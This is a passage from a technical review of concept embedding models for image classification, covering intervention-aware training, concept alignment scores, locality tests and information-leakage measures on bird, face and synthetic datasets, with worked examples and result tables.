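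The hybrid tolerates wrong values because its head largely ignores the labelled concepts, which is also why correct values do not help it. A CEM could tolerate wrong values for a similar reason. Switching concept i from "off" to "on" changes the sum for a species by the head's weights times (onᵢ − offᵢ). If the two vectors contain much the same evidence about the species, this change is small whether the new value is right or wrong.

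Correct concept values improve a CEM's predictions, so the model relies on its concepts at least partly. But wrong values test this reliance more severely than the same number of correct ones. If 95 per cent of concept scores are already on the right side of one half, a correct value usually adjusts the score only slightly, while a wrong value usually reverses a correct score. A CEM still predicts well after several such reversals, which suggests that much of its evidence about the species comes from something other than whether each concept is on or off.

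A model that can still use the photograph helps a user who may mislabel a beak, but not one who asks what the model would predict if the bird were different. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues give the example of a black bird with a black beak, which a CBM might classify as a raven instead of a crow if the user changed its size from "medium" to "large". In a CEM, the "on" vector for "large" comes from a photograph of a crow, so it may still contain evidence for a crow. If the prediction doesn't change, the user can't tell whether size is unimportant for distinguishing the two birds or the evidence in the vectors outweighed the change.

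### Training a model to ask for corrections

A person will rarely check all 112 concepts for a bird. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) shows that correcting only some concepts can make predictions worse. The choice of which concepts the person checks first therefore matters, as does whether the model was trained to handle only a few corrections.

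RandInt prepares a CEM only roughly for corrections, because it treats all concepts as equally likely to be corrected and penalises a wrong label equally however many true values the model has received. The 2023 paper addresses both problems with the intervention-aware concept embedding model (IntCEM). It keeps the CEM's encoder and head and adds an intervention policy, a small network that takes the current bottleneck and a list of the concepts already corrected. The policy returns a probability for each remaining concept or group, and the user is asked about the most probable one.

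A training step simulates a short consultation:

1. The program replaces a random quarter of the concept groups with their true values, as RandInt does.
2. It draws a number T of further corrections, at most two early in training and at most six later.
3. The policy picks a concept, the program inserts the true value, and the model recomputes the bottleneck. This happens T times.
4. The head predicts the label from the bottleneck before and after these T corrections.

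The loss has three terms:

L = λroll·Lroll + Lpred + λconcept·Lconcept.

The last is the usual concept loss. The prediction loss combines the two label predictions,

Lpred = [CE(y, ŷ₀) + γᵀ·CE(y, ŷ_T)] / (1 + γᵀ),

where CE is the cross-entropy, ŷ₀ and ŷ_T are the predictions before and after the T corrections, and γᵀ is γ to the power T. With γ = 1.1, the value used in the experiments, the final prediction has 52 per cent of the weight after one correction and 64 per cent after six. An error therefore costs more when the model has had more help.

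The first term, Lroll, trains the policy to imitate an oracle called Skyline. At each step, Skyline picks the concept whose true value would most increase the probability of the correct label. This requires the correct label, so Skyline can be used in training but not at test time. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also train the policy directly with the prediction loss, using an approximation that lets gradients pass through the discrete choice of a concept.

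The table compares ways of choosing which concepts to correct when a quarter of the groups are corrected, which on CUB means 7 of 28. One way is to choose the most uncertain concept, the one whose score is nearest to one half. CooP, an earlier policy, combines this uncertainty with the expected change in the probability of the predicted class, so it avoids choosing an uncertain leg colour that would hardly affect the predicted class.

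| Choice of concepts | CUB, CEM | CUB, IntCEM | CelebA, CEM | CelebA, IntCEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.1 | 88.5 | 33.3 | 42.3 |
| Most uncertain | 88.6 | 93.4 | 38.7 | 50.8 |
| CooP | 89.1 | 94.7 | 38.8 | 50.7 |
| IntCEM's own policy | – | 94.1 | – | 47.6 |
| Skyline | 95.3 | 99.8 | 44.3 | 62.5 |

On birds, the new training and a better choice of questions improve accuracy about equally. With random questions, an IntCEM is 4.4 points more accurate than a CEM, and using CooP adds another 6.2. The learnt policy is no better than CooP on either dataset, and on faces it is three points worse. It is faster, though, taking 2.9 milliseconds per query on CUB against 4.8 for CooP. Simply asking about the most uncertain concept does almost as well as CooP.

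The policy may matter more during training than at test time. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained an IntCEM with random questions instead of questions chosen by the policy, its accuracy on CUB after random corrections stayed at 88.5 per cent. On CelebA, it fell from 42.3 to 33.5 per cent, about the level of an ordinary CEM.

Without corrections, the IntCEM scored 78.0 per cent on CUB, against 79.0 for the CEM, and 38.1 per cent on CelebA, against 31.0 for the CEM. Its concept scores on CUB were less accurate, with an AUC of 92.5 against 94.5, and the AUC fell to 89.6 when the experimenters gave the policy loss five times as much weight. They suspect that training with corrections lets the model make more mistakes when it receives none. Each pass through the training data also took about 60 per cent longer.

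The IntCEM lacked the CEM's tolerance of wrong concept values. Its accuracy dropped sharply after a few wrong values, and faster when its own policy chose the concepts. This supports the view that the CEM's tolerance came partly from a weak response to corrections of any kind. An IntCEM is therefore safer with a reliable expert than with a careless or hostile one.

### Reusing past corrections

An ordinary correction affects only one prediction, so the model makes the same mistake on the next similar photograph. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2024) adds a memory that stores each correction with an encoding of the input that prompted it. When the encoding of a new input is close enough to a stored one, the model applies the old correction automatically. The memory can also flag inputs that resemble past mistakes so a person can check them.

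On altered CUB photographs, the memory raised label accuracy from 64.8 to 69.1 per cent, while fine-tuning the model raised it to 74.7. On the photographs that matched a stored mistake, accuracy rose from 5.0 to 88.7 per cent, which implies that the memory intervened on only about one photograph in twenty. On digit images, where the training data contained very few nines, the memory reached 94.0 per cent and fine-tuning 91.8.

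Steinmann and colleagues used independently trained scalar CBMs, in which a stored value has the same meaning for every input. In a CEM, the stored value would select a vector computed from the new photograph. In the numerical example, the same correction added 2.7 to a species' sum for one photograph and nothing for another, so a correction that worked for one photograph may not work for another.

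### A correction that changes nothing

The XOR model from the previous section is an extreme case, because correcting p₂, the score for concept 2, never changes its prediction. Its head predicts 1 when p₁(1 − x₂) + (1 − p₁)x₂, a coordinate of concept 1's vector, exceeds 0.5. This expression depends on x₂ but not on p₂.

Suppose the true point is (0.8, 0.6), so both concepts are present and the label is 0, but a faulty sensor reports (0.8, 0.4). The model scores concept 1 at 0.998 and concept 2 at about 0.12. The head reads 0.60 and wrongly predicts 1. A user who knows that concept 2 is present sets its score to 1. Both displayed scores are now right, but the head still reads 0.60 and predicts 1. She can get the right label only by making a false correction. If she sets concept 1 to absent, the head reads 0.4 and predicts 0.

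RandInt doesn't necessarily prevent this, because it replaces scores on training inputs where the copy is also correct. Replacing p₂ with c₂ doesn't affect the head's input, and replacing p₁ with c₁ only moves a score that was already on the correct side of one half to 0 or 1. The model therefore predicts the correct label under every pattern of replacements. Larger head weights can bring the training loss arbitrarily close to zero, so no term in the loss penalises the copy. The copy and the correction would conflict only if the training data included inputs, such as noisy ones, from which the network misjudges concept 2.

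Other solutions with the same training accuracy respond better to the correction. For example, concept 2's vector could contain a matching coordinate, p₂(1 − x₁) + (1 − p₂)x₁, and the head could predict 1 when the two coordinates add up to more than 1. With the faulty reading, they add up to about 1.33. After the user corrects concept 2, the sum is 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.80, and the head correctly predicts 0. Even this model follows the correction only when x₁ is further from 0.5 than the faulty reading of x₂. RandInt doesn't determine which of these solutions a network will learn.

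Espinosa Zarlenga recommends training models to predict well when all their concepts have their true values. On clean XOR data, this does not rule out the copy either, since the first model already predicts every label correctly with true values. The 2022 paper reports corrections for birds and faces but not for XOR, so it doesn't show which solution its trained networks found. On other datasets, Parisini and colleagues found that a CEM's vectors contained more information about other concepts when training replaced more of the scores.

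## Whether a concept's vector matches its name

A CEM's training loss does not require the vector for "white wings" to describe only white wings. When a paper calls such a vector interpretable, the word may mean any of three things. The vector is readable if one can tell from it whether the concept is present. It is pure if it contains no other information. It is grounded if the network computed it from the part of the photograph where the concept would appear.

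A vector can have some of these properties without the rest. Suppose every white-winged bird in a dataset appears against water and no other bird does. A vector that records only whether water is present would then be readable and pure, but it would have nothing to do with wings.

### The concept alignment score

An accurate concept score doesn't guarantee that the concept's vector matches its name, because the model computes the score before it mixes the "on" and "off" vectors. In 2022 Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore proposed the concept alignment score (CAS), which tests whether photographs with similar vectors for a concept also have the same label for it.

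1. For one concept, a clustering algorithm divides the N test photographs into ρ clusters according to their vectors.
2. The homogeneity of the clusters is h = 1 − H(C|Π)/H(C). Here H(C) is the entropy of the concept's true label, and H(C|Π) is the average entropy that remains once one knows a photograph's cluster.
3. The CAS is the average of h over all concepts and over values of ρ from 2 to N, in steps of 50.

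If four of eight photographs show birds with white wings, H(C) is 1 bit. Suppose the vectors form two clusters of four, one with three white-winged birds and the other with one. Each cluster has about 0.81 bits of uncertainty left, so h is 0.19. Splitting each cluster into pairs gives one pair with two white-winged birds, one with none and two mixed. Half the photographs are then in pure clusters and half in clusters with 1 bit of uncertainty, so h is 0.5. With eight clusters of one photograph each, h is 1 whatever the vectors contain.

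The score therefore has a floor well above zero. If half of a large test set has the concept, even random pairs of photographs give an h of about 0.5. The CAS is useful for comparing models, but a score of 80 doesn't mean that 80 per cent of the vectors are right.

The table gives the 2022 results, multiplied by 100. The team clustered the logits for scalar CBMs. For hybrids, they clustered each concept's number together with all the unlabelled neurons.

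| Task | No concepts | Hard CBM | Soft CBM | Hybrid CBM | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 79.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 98.8 |
| Trigonometry | 63.0 | 85.8 | 97.8 | 73.8 | 97.6 |
| Dot | 57.3 | 93.4 | 87.9 | 72.7 | 96.0 |
| CUB | 82.1 | 81.2 | 80.8 | 83.2 | 86.1 |
| CelebA | 71.7 | 74.5 | 75.6 | 77.5 | 79.5 |

The CEM scores highest on both photograph datasets and close to the best on the synthetic tasks, which is reasonable evidence that its vectors are readable. The comparison with the hybrid is less informative, because on CUB the hybrid represents each concept with one number specific to that concept and 1,680 shared with every other concept.

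### Why a high score does not show purity

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also plotted the "white wings" vectors with t-SNE, a method that arranges long vectors on a plane so that similar ones stay close together. The photographs formed two clear groups, one with white wings and one without. The hybrid's unlabelled neurons separated them less clearly. But each of the CEM's two groups contained smaller clumps that corresponded to species. For random test photographs, the five nearest "white wings" vectors tended to come from birds of the same kind. Three other concepts, including "brown upperparts", showed the same pattern.

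The 2022 paper presents this as a strength because the hierarchy sorts photographs first by concept and then by species. It is also direct evidence that the vectors are not pure. CUB gives every photograph of a species the same concept labels, so a "white wings" vector that reveals the species also reveals the labels of the other 111 concepts.

The CAS can't detect this, because it compares the clusters with one concept at a time and doesn't penalise any other information in the vectors. For example, a model could use the same vector for all 112 concepts and encode only the species in it. With one cluster per species, every cluster is pure for every concept, so h is always 1. Most terms in the average use more clusters than there are species (200), so this model would get a very high CAS even though none of its vectors describes a particular concept.

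The "no concepts" column shows a real case of this on CUB, where a network trained without concept labels scored higher than both scalar CBMs. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that many bird concepts occur only in certain species, so a network that groups photographs by species also groups them by concept. On CelebA, where they balanced the concepts across classes, the same kind of network had the lowest score.

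A later model improved the CAS but worsened purity on one dataset. In *Towards Robust and Reliable Concept Representations*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) added to the CEM an encoder that absorbs features irrelevant to the concepts, and a loss that trains the head on "on" vectors blended with the concept's average "on" vector. On CUB, the CAS rose from 86.1 to 93.2, but an impurity score, which measures how much one concept's representation reveals about the others, worsened from 43.5 to 56.5. On CelebA, both measures improved.

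Cai and colleagues attribute the higher impurity on CUB to correlated concepts, such as a black back and black underparts, which the impurity score treats as independent. But the ordinary CEM had the same correlated concepts and a lower impurity score, so correlation alone cannot explain the increase.

Their blending loss also raises the question of how much a concept's vector should vary. They consider it a flaw that a concept's vector differs between photographs that all show the concept. But a CEM with a linear head gets its extra capacity from this variation, so some of the inconsistency is useful. In their tests, a small weight on the blending loss slightly improved label accuracy on CUB, but raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 reduced accuracy from 79.8 to 78.3 per cent.

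### Predicting concepts that the model never learnt

In their 2022 paper, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues give another argument for the quality of the vectors. They took the CEM and the hybrid they had trained on only 28 of the 112 bird concepts, froze both, and fitted a linear classifier for each of the other 84 concepts, using the whole bottleneck of 448 numbers as input. The classifiers were right 94.33 per cent of the time with the CEM's bottleneck and 91.83 per cent with the hybrid's, so the CEM led to about 30 per cent fewer errors. The researchers conclude that the CEM's representations are considerably more interpretable.

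The test shows that the CEM's bottleneck is a richer source of features, but not whether any one vector matches its name, because each classifier took all 28 vectors as input. The result counts against purity, since the bottleneck contained information about 84 concepts that none of its vectors is named after. However, all images of a species share the same concept labels, so any bottleneck that identifies the species can easily provide this information. The accuracies are also less impressive than they look, because many concepts in CUB are absent much more often than present, and a classifier that always guessed "absent" would do well.

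### Whether a score depends on the right pixels

Tests of grounding began with scalar CBMs. Sinha and Zhang report that in 2021 Margeloiu and colleagues tested these models with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels a prediction depends on. The maps for individual concepts often highlighted the background as well as the relevant part of the object.

In *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), Huang, Song and colleagues removed a bird's head from a photograph, and the probability that a scalar CBM assigned to "grey forehead" fell only from 86.4 to 82.7 per cent. To measure such failures, they draw a box of fixed size around the point that matters most for a concept's prediction and count how often the box contains the body part the concept describes. Existing CBMs did poorly. Huang and colleagues suspect that the cause is average pooling, which merges the features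 of all image regions before the network predicts any concept. The ResNets in most CEM experiments also use average pooling, so a CEM could have the same weakness. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) proposes one remedy, which ties each prediction to an image region but also uses only one number per concept.

A study that did include CEMs is *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024). It defines a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels that is enough to determine the concept. A model respects locality if changes outside this region don't affect the concept's score. Raman and colleagues test this in three ways:

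- They search for the change outside the region that moves the score the most.
- They compare inputs from the dataset that share the concept's true value but differ in other concepts, and record the largest difference in score.
- They black out the concept's own region, then the region of an unrelated concept, and compare the average changes in score. The change should be large in the first case and small in the second.

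The images used in the search had a triangle or a square at each of several positions. The shapes were independent of one another, so a model gained nothing by looking at the wrong position. Every scalar CBM learnt the concepts perfectly, yet changes outside a concept's position could shift its score by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers. In the direct comparison, the shift was 1.00 for a seven-layer scalar CBM and 0.72 for a CEM. Neither weight decay nor adversarial training solved the problem without reducing accuracy.

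The table shows the average change in concept scores after masking. COCO is a collection of everyday scenes, and its concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons.

| Dataset | Model | Own region masked | Unrelated region masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Scalar CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| COCO | Scalar CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | CEM | 0.024 | 0.020 |

Raman and colleagues recommend CEMs as one way to reduce locality problems, but their masking results give little support for this. A CEM's scores change less when an unrelated part is masked, but they also barely change when the relevant part is masked. On COCO, the scalar CBM's scores change more when the object itself is masked than when something unrelated is, while the CEM's scores change almost equally little in both cases. The paper also reports that masking an unrelated shape in the synthetic images changed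 the CEM's scores by 0.355 and the scalar CBM's by only 0.052, although the table's caption says the team skipped this test.

On CUB, the labels themselves encourage a model to ignore locality. If a photograph hides the tail of a white-tailed species, its label still says "white tail", and the model can get this right only by inferring it from the rest of the bird. Raman and colleagues prove a bound on how well such inference can work. Suppose a model knows some concepts perfectly and has s rules of the form "if the breast is white, the tail is white". Each rule is right with probability at least 1 − α when it applies, and each applies with probability at least β. A predictor that never looks at the tail then errs with probability at most

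α + (1 − β)ˢ.

With α = 0.05, β = 0.5 and five rules, the bound is about 8 per cent. The proof multiplies the probabilities that successive rules don't apply, so it needs the rules' conditions to be independent. Bird colours often aren't independent. Training on more varied combinations of concepts weakens such rules, and in the experiments it made scores more stable across inputs with the same concept value.

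A birdwatcher might also infer the colour of a hidden tail from the species, and she would usually be right. But if she sees a high score for "white tail", she will probably assume the model detected a white tail in the photograph, and she can't tell from the score whether it did.

In practice, concepts can also measure as pure while being poorly grounded. On the synthetic images, Raman and colleagues computed two measures of how much information concepts share, including the niche impurity score from *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023). All the scalar CBMs had little impurity by both measures, even the deep ones whose concept scores depended heavily on the wrong pixels.

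### Representation integrity

*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* examines the filters of the image network, an earlier stage of the computation. Each filter responds to a visual pattern, and averaging its response over a photograph gives one number. The paper correlates this number with each concept's labels and calls the absolute correlation the filter's selectivity for that concept. It then sorts the filters into 16 groups with similar responses and computes three quantities.

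- Group coherence (GC) divides each filter's selectivity for its group's main concept by its highest selectivity for any concept, and averages the result. It is close to 1 if the filters in each group agree on one concept.
- Concept coverage (CC) is the share of a concept's relevant filters that belong to the group most selective for that concept, averaged over concepts.
- The concept integrity score is √(GC × CC), so it is high only if both are high.

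The experiments compare a scalar CBM, a CEM, and LDCBM, which is a scalar CBM with an extra loss that makes filters respond alike within a group and differently between groups. The last two columns give label accuracy in per cent, with and without the background.

| Dataset | Model | GC | CC | Integrity | Original | Background masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | CBM | 0.610 | 0.409 | 0.500 | 65.3 | 36.0 |
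| | CEM | 0.759 | 0.172 | 0.362 | 68.8 | 35.4 |
| | LDCBM | 0.858 | 0.443 | 0.617 | 68.7 | 40.2 |
| AwA2 | CBM | 0.681 | 0.243 | 0.406 | 75.4 | 45.2 |
| | CEM | 0.717 | 0.174 | 0.353 | 77.4 | 37.1 |
| | LDCBM | 0.730 | 0.264 | 0.439 | 75.9 | 54.2 |
| CelebA | CBM | 0.789 | 0.148 | 0.341 | 51.2 | 30.0 |
| | CEM | 0.779 | 0.173 | 0.367 | 53.2 | 26.8 |
| | LDCBM | 0.789 | 0.206 | 0.403 | 53.2 | 37.0 |

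The CEM's lower integrity on CUB and AwA2 comes from its low coverage, since the filters relevant to a concept are scattered over several groups. This is weak evidence about the concept vectors, because a CEM's generators can combine filters from any group and could produce a pure or impure vector however the filters are grouped. With 16 groups for 112 bird concepts, most concepts can't be the main concept of any group. The score is also sensitive to the number of groups. For LDCBM on CUB, it falls from 0.693 with 8 groups to 0.383 with 64, a larger difference than any between models in the table. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the paper warns that high integrity does not prove grounding.

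### Changing the background

The same table also gives results with the background masked. Masking reduced the CEM's label accuracy more than the scalar CBM's on all three datasets. On AwA2, the CEM lost 40 points and the scalar CBM lost 30. But the CEM's concept accuracy fell slightly less, for example from 94.1 to 91.2 per cent on AwA2, compared with 93.3 to 90.2 for the scalar CBM. The CEM's larger loss of label accuracy therefore does not show in the concept scores. The background must have affected the label through the vectors, probably through parts that the scores do not reflect.

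Cai and colleagues compared CUB photographs with copies that show the same birds against different backgrounds, and measured how much the direction of each concept's vector changed. A vector for "white wings" should stay almost the same, because the wings are the same in both images. The CEM's vectors changed considerably, and more than those of the modified model.

Label accuracy followed a similar pattern. When random new backgrounds replaced those in the original photographs, the CEM's accuracy fell from 79.0 to 60.2 per cent and a soft CBM's from 74.2 to 59.0, so the CEM's lead shrank from 4.8 points to 1.2. The modified model's vectors were less sensitive to the background, but its accuracy still fell by almost 16 points, from 79.8 to 64.1 per cent.

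## Information leakage: what else the vectors carry

The background experiments suggest that a CEM's vectors carry information that its scores don't show. Leakage is any information in a learnt concept representation beyond what the concept's true value conveys. It also occurs in scalar CBMs, and researchers developed most measures of leakage for those models.

Parisini and colleagues (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2026) give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers. If the biopsy contains hints of this, the network may learn to encode them in its number for tumour grade. A clinician who corrects the grade then also overwrites the hints, and the recommendation may change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

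### Two kinds of leakage

Parisini and colleagues distinguish concepts-task leakage, which is extra information about the label, from interconcept leakage, which is extra information about another concept. Some information about the label and other concepts is legitimate, because knowing that a bird has white wings narrows down its species and makes certain other concepts more likely. They therefore count as leakage only the information beyond what the true concept values convey.

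Let ĉᵢ be the learnt representation of concept i, cᵢ its true value and y the label. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) of the concept is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)).

Dividing by the label's entropy keeps the score between 0 and 1. A negative difference means that the model learnt the concept poorly, so the formula replaces it with 0. The interconcept leakage score (ICL) of concepts i and j is

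ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

A model's CTL is the average over its concepts, and its ICL is the average over pairs of different concepts. Parisini and colleagues say that one model leaks more than another only when one score is clearly higher and the other is not clearly lower. The ICL is harder to interpret when concepts are probabilities or logits, because the entropy of a continuous quantity depends on how one estimates it. The CTL divides only by the entropy of the label, which is discrete in these tasks.

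The two-number XOR construction described earlier has the highest possible CTL for concept 1. The label is 1 when exactly one concept is present, and each concept is present half the time, independently of the other. Knowing only whether concept 1 is present leaves the label equally likely to be 0 or 1, so I(c₁; y) = 0. But the first coordinate of concept 1's vector exceeds 0.5 exactly when the label is 1, so I(v₁; y) = H(y) = 1 bit. CTL is therefore (1 − 0)/1 = 1.

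Concept 1's vector also determines whether concept 2 is present, although the two true concepts carry no information about each other. Here, the extra information about the label comes from what the vector reveals about concept 2. The two kinds of leakage can also occur separately. In the three-sign example, the scores could reveal more about the label by encoding the third sign, which had no concept label.

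The CTL scale is less intuitive for birds. With 200 equally common species, the label has log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits of entropy. The true value of a yes-or-no concept can supply at most 1 bit, or 13 per cent of the total. A "white wings" vector that identified the species perfectly would therefore have a CTL of at least 0.87.

Espinosa Zarlenga, who defends some leakage as useful, applies the same test, I(ĉᵢ; y) > I(cᵢ; y), under the name "task leakage".

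### Why concept accuracy misses leakage

Concept accuracy counts a score as correct if it is on the right side of one half, so everything else about the score is free to carry other information. Suppose a concept and a yes-or-no label are independent, and a model gives these scores:

| | Label 1 | Label 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Concept absent | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Concept accuracy is 100 per cent. Concept AUC is also 100, because a present concept always scores higher than an absent one. Yet the score determines the label, and its CTL is 1.

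Parisini and colleagues found trained models with this problem. They compared pairs of scalar CBMs with almost the same accuracy, and measured each model's shortfall when its head received the true value of every concept. The shortfall is the accuracy of a head trained separately on true concepts minus the accuracy of the model's own head on the same values. TabularToy is the three-sign task with all three concepts labelled, and 3dshapes contains images of a simple object in a coloured room. The weight λ again sets how much concept errors count in joint training.

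| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | Soft, λ = 5 | 99.3 | 99.0 | 0.0 |
| | Logit, λ = 5 | 99.5 | 99.1 | 30.1 |
| dSprites | Logit, λ = 5 | 99.3 | 96.5 | 0.0 |
| | Logit, λ = 0.5 | 99.2 | 96.5 | 13.9 |
| 3dshapes | Soft, λ = 0.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| | Soft, λ = 0.01 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 67.4 |

Both 3dshapes models look perfect before anyone corrects their concepts. But setting every concept to its true value drops the second model's accuracy from 100 to about 33 per cent, because its head depended on small variations in the scores that the corrections removed. The CTL and ICL scores identified the leakier model in all three pairs.

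### The older impurity scores

The Oracle Impurity Score (OIS), from *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, is also meant to measure how much information a concept's representation carries about other concepts. Computing it requires training a small neural network for each ordered pair of concepts to predict the true value of one from the learnt representation of the other. The network's AUC is then compared with the AUC achievable from the other concept's true values. The 112 bird concepts require 12,432 networks.

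The OIS doesn't measure concepts-task leakage, and Parisini and colleagues found two further faults. First, it gave independently trained CBMs with binary concepts scores similar to those of models with substantial leakage. These CBMs should score zero, because they learn their concepts without the label and pass on only zeros and ones. Second, OIS scores for the same model varied between evaluations, because each evaluation trains new networks. The variation was usually too large to distinguish a leaky model from a clean one.

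The Niche Impurity Score (NIS) measures how well the representations of several other concepts together predict a concept. It was high for binary CBMs on every dataset and tended to be lower for models with more leakage, so a low NIS is weak evidence that concepts are pure. This affects the locality experiments of Raman and colleagues, which used the NIS as one of two impurity measures.

Parisini and colleagues also trained many scalar CBMs on eight versions of their datasets and correlated each score with the shortfall after full correction. The correlation for CTL ranged from 0.49 on photographs of skin lesions to 0.84 on one version of 3dshapes, and was statistically significant on all eight. CTL had a higher correlation than the OIS on every version, but ICL did on only five, although they write that both new scores outperform the OIS across all datasets.

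### What causes leakage in scalar models

The experiments on scalar CBMs tested four causes.

The first cause of leakage is weak concept supervision. Leakage fell as λ rose, but it never reached zero. One likely reason is that the concept loss differs very little between confident scores. If a concept is present, the loss is 0.010 for a score of 0.99 and 0.001 for a score of 0.999, so a model can use such differences to encode other information with almost no increase in the loss. Very high values of λ caused other problems. On TabularToy, only three of five training runs exceeded 90 per cent label accuracy when λ was 10 or more, and on 3dshapes leakage in soft models rose again.

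An over-expressive encoding, one that can represent much more than the concept's labels, also increases leakage. Logit models leaked more than soft ones even at their best values of λ, and stronger supervision reduced their leakage less. When λ was low, the two leaked about equally. The probabilities 0.99 and 0.999 differ by only 0.009, but their logits are 4.6 and 6.9, a difference a linear head can easily use.

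Parisini and colleagues tested incomplete concept sets by removing some concepts from each of five datasets and training soft CBMs at three levels of λ. Leakage was higher than with the full sets in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Label accuracy stayed about the same at low λ, because the remaining scores encoded the missing information, but it fell at high λ.

A head that is too simple for the task has a similar effect. For TabularToy, the experimenters changed the label from "at least two signs are positive" to a rule that subtracts the product of the first two signs from the total before comparing it with two. A linear head trained on the true concepts got only 69 per cent of the new labels right, so the encoder can improve accuracy by computing part of the answer and passing it on in the scores. But the new rule is equivalent to requiring the third sign and at least one of the others to be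 positive, which a linear head could in principle represent exactly, so TabularToy is not a clean test of a head that is too simple. Across three datasets and three levels of λ, leakage was higher in seven of nine comparisons, and strong supervision generally didn't offset it.

A CEM's encoding is over-expressive by design because it uses a whole vector for a yes-or-no property. Its accuracy advantage is mainly on incomplete concept sets, where leakage is also most likely. It also usually has a linear head.

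### Leakage in concept embedding models

Parisini and colleagues could not apply the CTL and ICL to a CEM's vectors directly. Estimates of mutual information have a bias that depends on how many numbers a variable contains. Subtracting an estimate for a single true value from one for a 16-number vector would mix this bias with the leakage. They therefore dropped the subtraction and compared CEMs whose vectors all had the same length, using three averages:

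- label information, the average of I(vᵢ; y)/H(y) over concepts;
- cross-concept information, the average of I(vᵢ; cⱼ)/H(cⱼ) over pairs of different concepts;
- own-concept information, the average of I(vᵢ; cᵢ)/H(cᵢ) over concepts.

These averages can rank CEMs but, unlike the CTL, they are not zero when there is no leakage, because even a vector that encodes only its own concept contains some information about the label if the concept is relevant to the task.

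Among the CEMs they trained, those with more label information in their vectors had higher label accuracy. Concept accuracy did not correlate with either. When they plotted a concept's vectors in two dimensions, the points clustered clearly by label. They take these results as evidence that CEMs rely heavily on concepts-task leakage, and also cite the 2022 paper's appendix, where removing up to 90 per cent of the bird concepts left label accuracy essentially unchanged. The correlation between label information and label accuracy would be weaker evidence alone, because any accurate model needs label information in its bottleneck. But if that information came from better-learnt concepts, concept accuracy should have risen too.

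The vectors also clustered by the values of other concepts. Giving the concept loss more weight reduces interconcept leakage in a scalar CBM. In a CEM, raising this weight or the share of scores that RandInt replaces during training made the vectors more informative about their own concepts but also, to a similar degree, about the other concepts. The team found no setting that improved concept learning while reducing interconcept leakage.

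Part of such a rise can be harmless when concepts are correlated. If most birds with white wings also have white breasts, a vector that encodes white wings more accurately will also predict white breasts better. But in the basic versions of dSprites and 3dshapes, the concepts are uncorrelated by design, so a vector that predicts another concept must contain information beyond its own concept.

Parisini and colleagues also calculated the CTL and ICL of the CEMs' concept probabilities, which are the displayed scores. Both fell as supervision increased, as they do in scalar CBMs. They conclude that the leaked information moves out of the scores and into the vectors. An audit of the scores alone would therefore find less leakage in a strongly supervised CEM than in a weakly supervised one, even though the strongly supervised CEM's vectors contain more information about other concepts.

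The third form of leakage they report is alignment leakage, described earlier, in which the vector matching a concept's true value is more informative about the label than the other vector. Their measure adds two differences. For inputs that have the concept, the difference is the label information in the "on" vectors minus that in the "off" vectors. For inputs without the concept, the subtraction is reversed. Zero means that neither kind of vector is more informative, and the maximum is 2. Alignment leakage appeared on every dataset except dSprites, 3dshapes and the skin-lesion photographs, so training with random corrections can cause it but does not always do so.

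In a scalar CBM, a large shortfall after full correction reliably indicates leakage, but a CEM can leak heavily with no shortfall because the vector that the correction selects may itself encode the label.

### The same information as a merit

In 2022 Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had already measured how much information a CEM's bottleneck retains, and they presented this retention as a strength. They used the information plane, which plots the bottleneck's mutual information with the input against its mutual information with the label as training proceeds. They expected scalar bottlenecks to discard information about the input to satisfy both the concept loss and the task loss, and vector bottlenecks to avoid this compromise.

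CEMs and hybrids gained information about the input throughout training, while scalar CBMs and networks without concepts tended to lose some. The paper concludes that the CEM "overcomes the information bottleneck" and offers this as a plausible explanation for the model's combination of high label and concept accuracy.

The levels in these plots depend on how the information was estimated. A network computes its bottleneck exactly from the input, so the estimate would be infinite without added noise. The researchers added random noise whose variance grew with the number of values in the bottleneck, because the estimate also grows with that number. The directions of the curves are therefore safer to compare than their heights when bottlenecks differ in size. The network without concepts had as many neurons as the hybrid and still lost information, so size alone doesn't explain the result.

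The information plane also treats the bottleneck as a whole, so it cannot show whether each concept's vector matches its name. On XOR, the label can be determined by two perfectly pure concepts together or, in the two-number construction, by concept 1's vector alone. The bottleneck and label share 1 bit of information in both cases, but the CTL distinguishes them because it examines one concept at a time.

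The two papers disagree more about what the measurements mean than about the measurements themselves. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues write that all input information in a CEM flows through the concepts, because the concept labels supervise the whole vector. But the labels directly supervise only the scores. The retained information passes through vectors named after concepts, but it isn't necessarily about those concepts.

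### An audit of the bird models

Saralajew and colleagues measured more directly, on CUB, how much information about the species the vectors carry beyond the scores. They trained two kinds of model, CEMs and jointly trained scalar CBMs, then froze them and fitted linear classifiers, called probes, to predict the species. One probe received the concept scores, a second received the scores rounded to 0 or 1, and a third received the CEM's vectors. If the scores contain everything the model uses, a probe on the scores should be about as accurate as the model.

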